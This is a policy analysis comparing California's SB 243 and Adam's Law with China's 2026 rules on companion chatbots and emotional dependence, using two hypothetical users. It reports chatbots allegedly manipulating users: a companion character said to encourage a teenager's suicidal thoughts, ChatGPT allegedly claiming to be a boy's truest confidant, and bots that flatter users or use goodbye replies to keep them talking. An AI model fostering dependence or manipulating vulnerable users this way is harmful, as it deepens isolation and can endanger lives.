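| Stated preference for a person or an AI | A change in whom people would like to turn to | Whom they actually turn to, and whether they could manage without the chatbot |
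| Behavioural choice, such as staying to say goodbye | What people do when they are free to do otherwise | Whether they acted from need, politeness or curiosity |
| Conversation logs | Confiding, affection and deference, in people's own words | Lost sleep, neglected friends and anything else the user never types |
| Abstention, such as two weeks without an assistant | What chatbot use had displaced, and how people cope without it | People who refuse to stop, and the effects of a longer break |

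## Laws aimed at dependence: California and China

California and China both regulate chatbots that people may become attached to, but neither has defined dependence. California's first law, SB 243, deals mostly with suicide, and a second will limit children's time with chatbots from July 2027. China's rules, in force since July 2026, forbid companies from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age. An adult who confides in a general-purpose assistant for half an hour every night would probably notice little difference under any of these laws.

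### The deaths behind the laws

*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes the best-known lawsuit. After a Florida teenager died by suicide, his mother sued Character.AI and Google, alleging that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. The parties settled, so no court decided whether her allegations were true.

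Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleged, in Senate testimony that Shi and colleagues quote, that the chatbot had presented itself as his truest confidant and claimed to know him better than his brother did.

Both families describe a bond that grew over months and a chatbot's failure to respond safely to a suicidal teenager. A law can address either problem, and California began mainly with the second. According to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), the bill aims to reduce emotional manipulation, particularly in how chatbots respond to self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

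When China drafted its rules, it had seen no death as widely publicised as the one in the Character.AI case, but Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese policy discussions often cited that case. The government also had a long record of limiting how much minors play video games. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and not with real people. Agreeing with that statement doesn't show that a child has stopped seeing friends.

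### California: SB 243 and Adam's Law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can give humanlike replies, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, along with some video game characters and voice assistants.

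Companies must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable steps against sexual content, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

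That reminder is the only provision that deals with prolonged use. From July 2027 companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but they don't have to report how long users talk or whether users struggle to stop. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A missing crisis referral would support such a claim, but dependence alone would not, because the law doesn't require companies to prevent it.

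In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept companion chatbots away from children if they could foreseeably encourage self-harm or behave in other harmful ways. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), goes much further on dependence. From 1 July 2027, companies that admit users under 18 must by default:

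- limit each session to one hour, and the total to two hours a day;
- turn off push notifications;
- stop the chatbot from using past conversations in later ones, with some exceptions from age 16.

Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, flattering the child excessively, discouraging breaks or claiming a special understanding of the child.

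Experiments give some support to the rules on flattery and breaks. Agreeable chatbots made adults more inclined to seek their advice, and chatbots' replies to a goodbye kept people talking. Support for restricting memory is weaker, because memory made little difference to the adults in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

The penalties could be large. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so one that affected 10,000 children could cost a company

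10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

Families can also sue, but they must show serious distress to claim for emotional harm. A child who has given up football to spend time with a chatbot might not meet that standard.

Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and removes SB 243's duties towards known minors, but most of its new duties start six months later. As the text stands, state law would not require break reminders for children in the first half of 2027.

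### China: a ban on inducing dependence

China published draft rules in December 2025. The final rules were published on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer service and educational tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

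The Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), cited here from a full Japanese translation of the final text, addresses dependence in several articles. Article 8 bans catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. Article 10 forbids companies to make replacing social contact a goal of the service. Article 18 requires companies to remind users about the time whenever they have used the service for more than two hours without a break. If a company finds that a user is becoming excessively dependent, it must also show a notice, such as a pop-up, that the replies come from AI.

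Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the two-hour reminder is for users who show signs of dependence, but the rules apply it to all continuous use.

The final rules are less explicit than the draft about the duty to detect dependence. The draft required companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. The final rules require companies to be able to warn of excessive dependence and to act when they find it, but do not define excessive dependence or specify how carefully companies must look for it. A company that looks less carefully will therefore find fewer users it has to warn.

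Under Article 19, when a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not use further conversation to hold them back. The "one more thing" reply that kept people talking in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues would appear to break this rule. Article 20 requires a service to give advance notice, where possible, when it closes. It does not mention changes to a chatbot's personality, so it might not have helped the Replika users who found their companions altered overnight.

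Companies must calm users in extreme distress and encourage them to seek help. If someone appears to be at risk of suicide, the company must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact. The draft rules had required a human to take over the conversation. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger appearing in what seemed a private conversation could make matters worse, and the final rules dropped the requirement.

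| Purpose | SB 243 (since January 2026) | Adam's Law (from July 2027) | China (since July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence: long use | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Default limits for children | Reminder every two hours for everyone |
| Dependence: chatbot's behaviour | No rule | Limits on flattery and on encouraging emotional reliance | Ban on inducing dependence |
| Dependence: leaving | No rule | Measures against discouraging breaks | Service must stop when asked |
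| Acute danger | Crisis referral | Crisis referral, plus a parent or direct crisis line if danger is imminent | Intervention and a call to a guardian or emergency contact |

Where no other law sets a penalty, fines in China range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $30,000), which is very little for a large company. Regulators can also order a company to suspend new registrations or stop the service, which would matter far more.

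### A teenager and an adult

Suppose Leo, who is 15, role-plays on a companion app from four until nine every day. Under SB 243 he gets one reminder, at seven o'clock, and only if the company knows he is a minor. He may get none if he said he was 18 when he signed up.

Adam's Law makes this harder to avoid because companies must either establish each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). Leo's app would then have to stop him after an hour in one session and after two hours in total for the day. But the law doesn't specify how long he must wait between sessions. The daily limit also applies to each company's chatbots separately, so he could still fill his five hours by using three companies' apps.

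In China, Leo would get reminders at six and eight. Companies could not lawfully offer him a virtual girlfriend, because the rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors. He could still spend five hours playing a detective's assistant unless his parents used the time limits that companies must offer. China therefore protects Leo more than California does from the content of his role-play, but less from its length.

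Adults are a harder case. Suppose Ruth began by asking a general-purpose assistant about work emails, and a year later spends half an hour every night telling it about her sister. Eichen and Leong think SB 243's definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what chatbots can do, not on how companies market them. But even if the law covers Ruth's assistant, she already knows that it is AI, so the main protection she would get is a crisis referral if she mentioned suicide.

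Adam's Law would affect her only if the company chose to apply the protections for children to everyone. The assistant would then have no memory of her earlier conversations until the company knew she was an adult, but she would never reach the one-hour limit.

Whether China's rules would cover Ruth depends on what counts as sustained emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing, made while the rules were still a draft. It would count a dialogue as emotional if at least two of three things were true:

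- the system was actively recognising the user's emotions;
- this affected its replies;
- it had a structured, empathetic style.

Under that test, the rules would probably cover Ruth's conversations about her sister but not her work questions, even though she uses the same app for both.

If the rules did apply, Ruth would never see the two-hour reminder, because she uses the assistant regularly but not for long sessions. Time limits suit Leo much better. The company might decide that Ruth was dependent and tell her that the replies come from AI, which she already knows. The ban on excessive catering could make more of a difference, since it might lead the assistant to question her account of a quarrel.

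### The case for following patterns of use

Shi and colleagues, writing before Adam's Law passed, argue that laws like SB 243 cover too few products and too short a period. They want legislators to state clearly that such laws cover general-purpose assistants, because people come to confide in these assistants without meaning to and their preferences then shift towards AI, as in the ChatGPT trial.

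Their criticism of SB 243's scope is partly out of date, or at least overstated, given how the law's definition works. Clearer wording would still help, because companies have reason to contest the definition. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their key products.

Their point about time is stronger, because each of Ruth's conversations could comply with SB 243 even if, over a year, she stopped confiding in anyone else. Shi and colleagues propose that companies warn new users that their preferences may shift, and notify people when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support. Chatbots would sometimes suggest that users take the same worry to a friend or a professional. Companies would also have to stop judging emotionally supportive conversations by time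 spent, return visits and other measures of engagement.

The last of these seems the most promising because it acts on the company's incentives and does not require Ruth to notice anything or the chatbot to interrupt her. A warning at sign-up is easy to add, but Ruth would have read it a year before it applied to her.

Shi and colleagues also want major platforms to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with loneliness and less human contact. Lonely people may use chatbots more anyway, so the audits would be far more informative if companies had to introduce changes, such as fewer notifications, for randomly chosen users first.

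### Privacy, choice and thin evidence

Tracking patterns of use requires monitoring people for longer. To find out whether Ruth confides more than she did a year ago, a company would have to keep and analyse a year of her most personal conversations. Limiting what the chatbot remembers, as Shi and colleagues also propose, would not remove the company's record. The company could also easily misjudge her, because automated detectors of emotional dependence can produce many false alarms.

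Age checks raise a similar problem. According to Eichen and Leong, California's proposed standard for checking age on the web accepts facial analysis or government identification, but not a user's own statement. It also allows cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor and reveal nothing else, which would remove much of the problem if companies used them. China requires people to register details such as their age and an emergency contact. Someone who turned to a chatbot because nobody else would find out might say less under such rules, or choose an unregulated service.

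Targeting protections more precisely can make the privacy problem worse. The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final rules for unclear definitions and for using a single standard to decide who is vulnerable. They propose taking users' mental condition into account. A depressed man of 40 may well need more protection than a contented one of 75, but to provide it the company would have to know that he was depressed.

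Laws against dependence also raise the question of how far the state should interfere with an adult's choice of company. In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compares China's draft with the laws in California and New York, and concludes that the American approach leaves artificial intimacy to the user and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and intervenes earlier. China's final rules intrude less on adults than this contrast suggests, because they don't limit how long adults can use chatbots and they allow them to have virtual partners.

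The objection is stronger against a compulsory limit on memory, which would make someone with a long illness explain it again every night. A default limit that adults could switch off would leave the choice to them and still affect people who never think about the setting.

There is little evidence for any particular rule. Singer and Sheehan write that the harms are still emerging and poorly understood, and that neither California's reliance on lawsuits nor China's detailed supervision has been tested at scale. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer cheap, reversible measures, but a weaker reason to do nothing, since letting users leave easily harms nobody even if it prevents little dependence.

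### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Reminding people that a chatbot is a machine could hurt those who are attached to one, even though it looks like the most harmless measure. Suppose Ruth has just described the worst day of her year, and a pop-up says she is talking to a machine. She already knew that, and the reminder may leave her feeling foolish as well as alone. Replika users described something like rejection when their companions suddenly turned cold, though a notice from the company might upset people less than a change in the companion.

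The benefit of reminders is doubtful too, since knowing that a reply came from an AI did not make people harder to sway in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A reminder may be important for a child who thinks the character is real, because it can correct that belief. It does much less for an adult who returns because the chatbot is kind and available at midnight.

China's rules require this notice specifically for users who seem excessively dependent, the people it is most likely to hurt. California's SB 243 puts it in the same message as the suggestion to take a break. The two could easily be separated, since a reminder that two hours have passed works just as well without saying that the user has been talking to an AI. Liu Xiaochun, a law scholar in Beijing quoted by Xinhua, would tell confused users "This is a machine, not a real person", but would also encourage them to spend time with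 friends and family. The second half of that advice would be more useful to Ruth if her sister is willing to talk when she calls.
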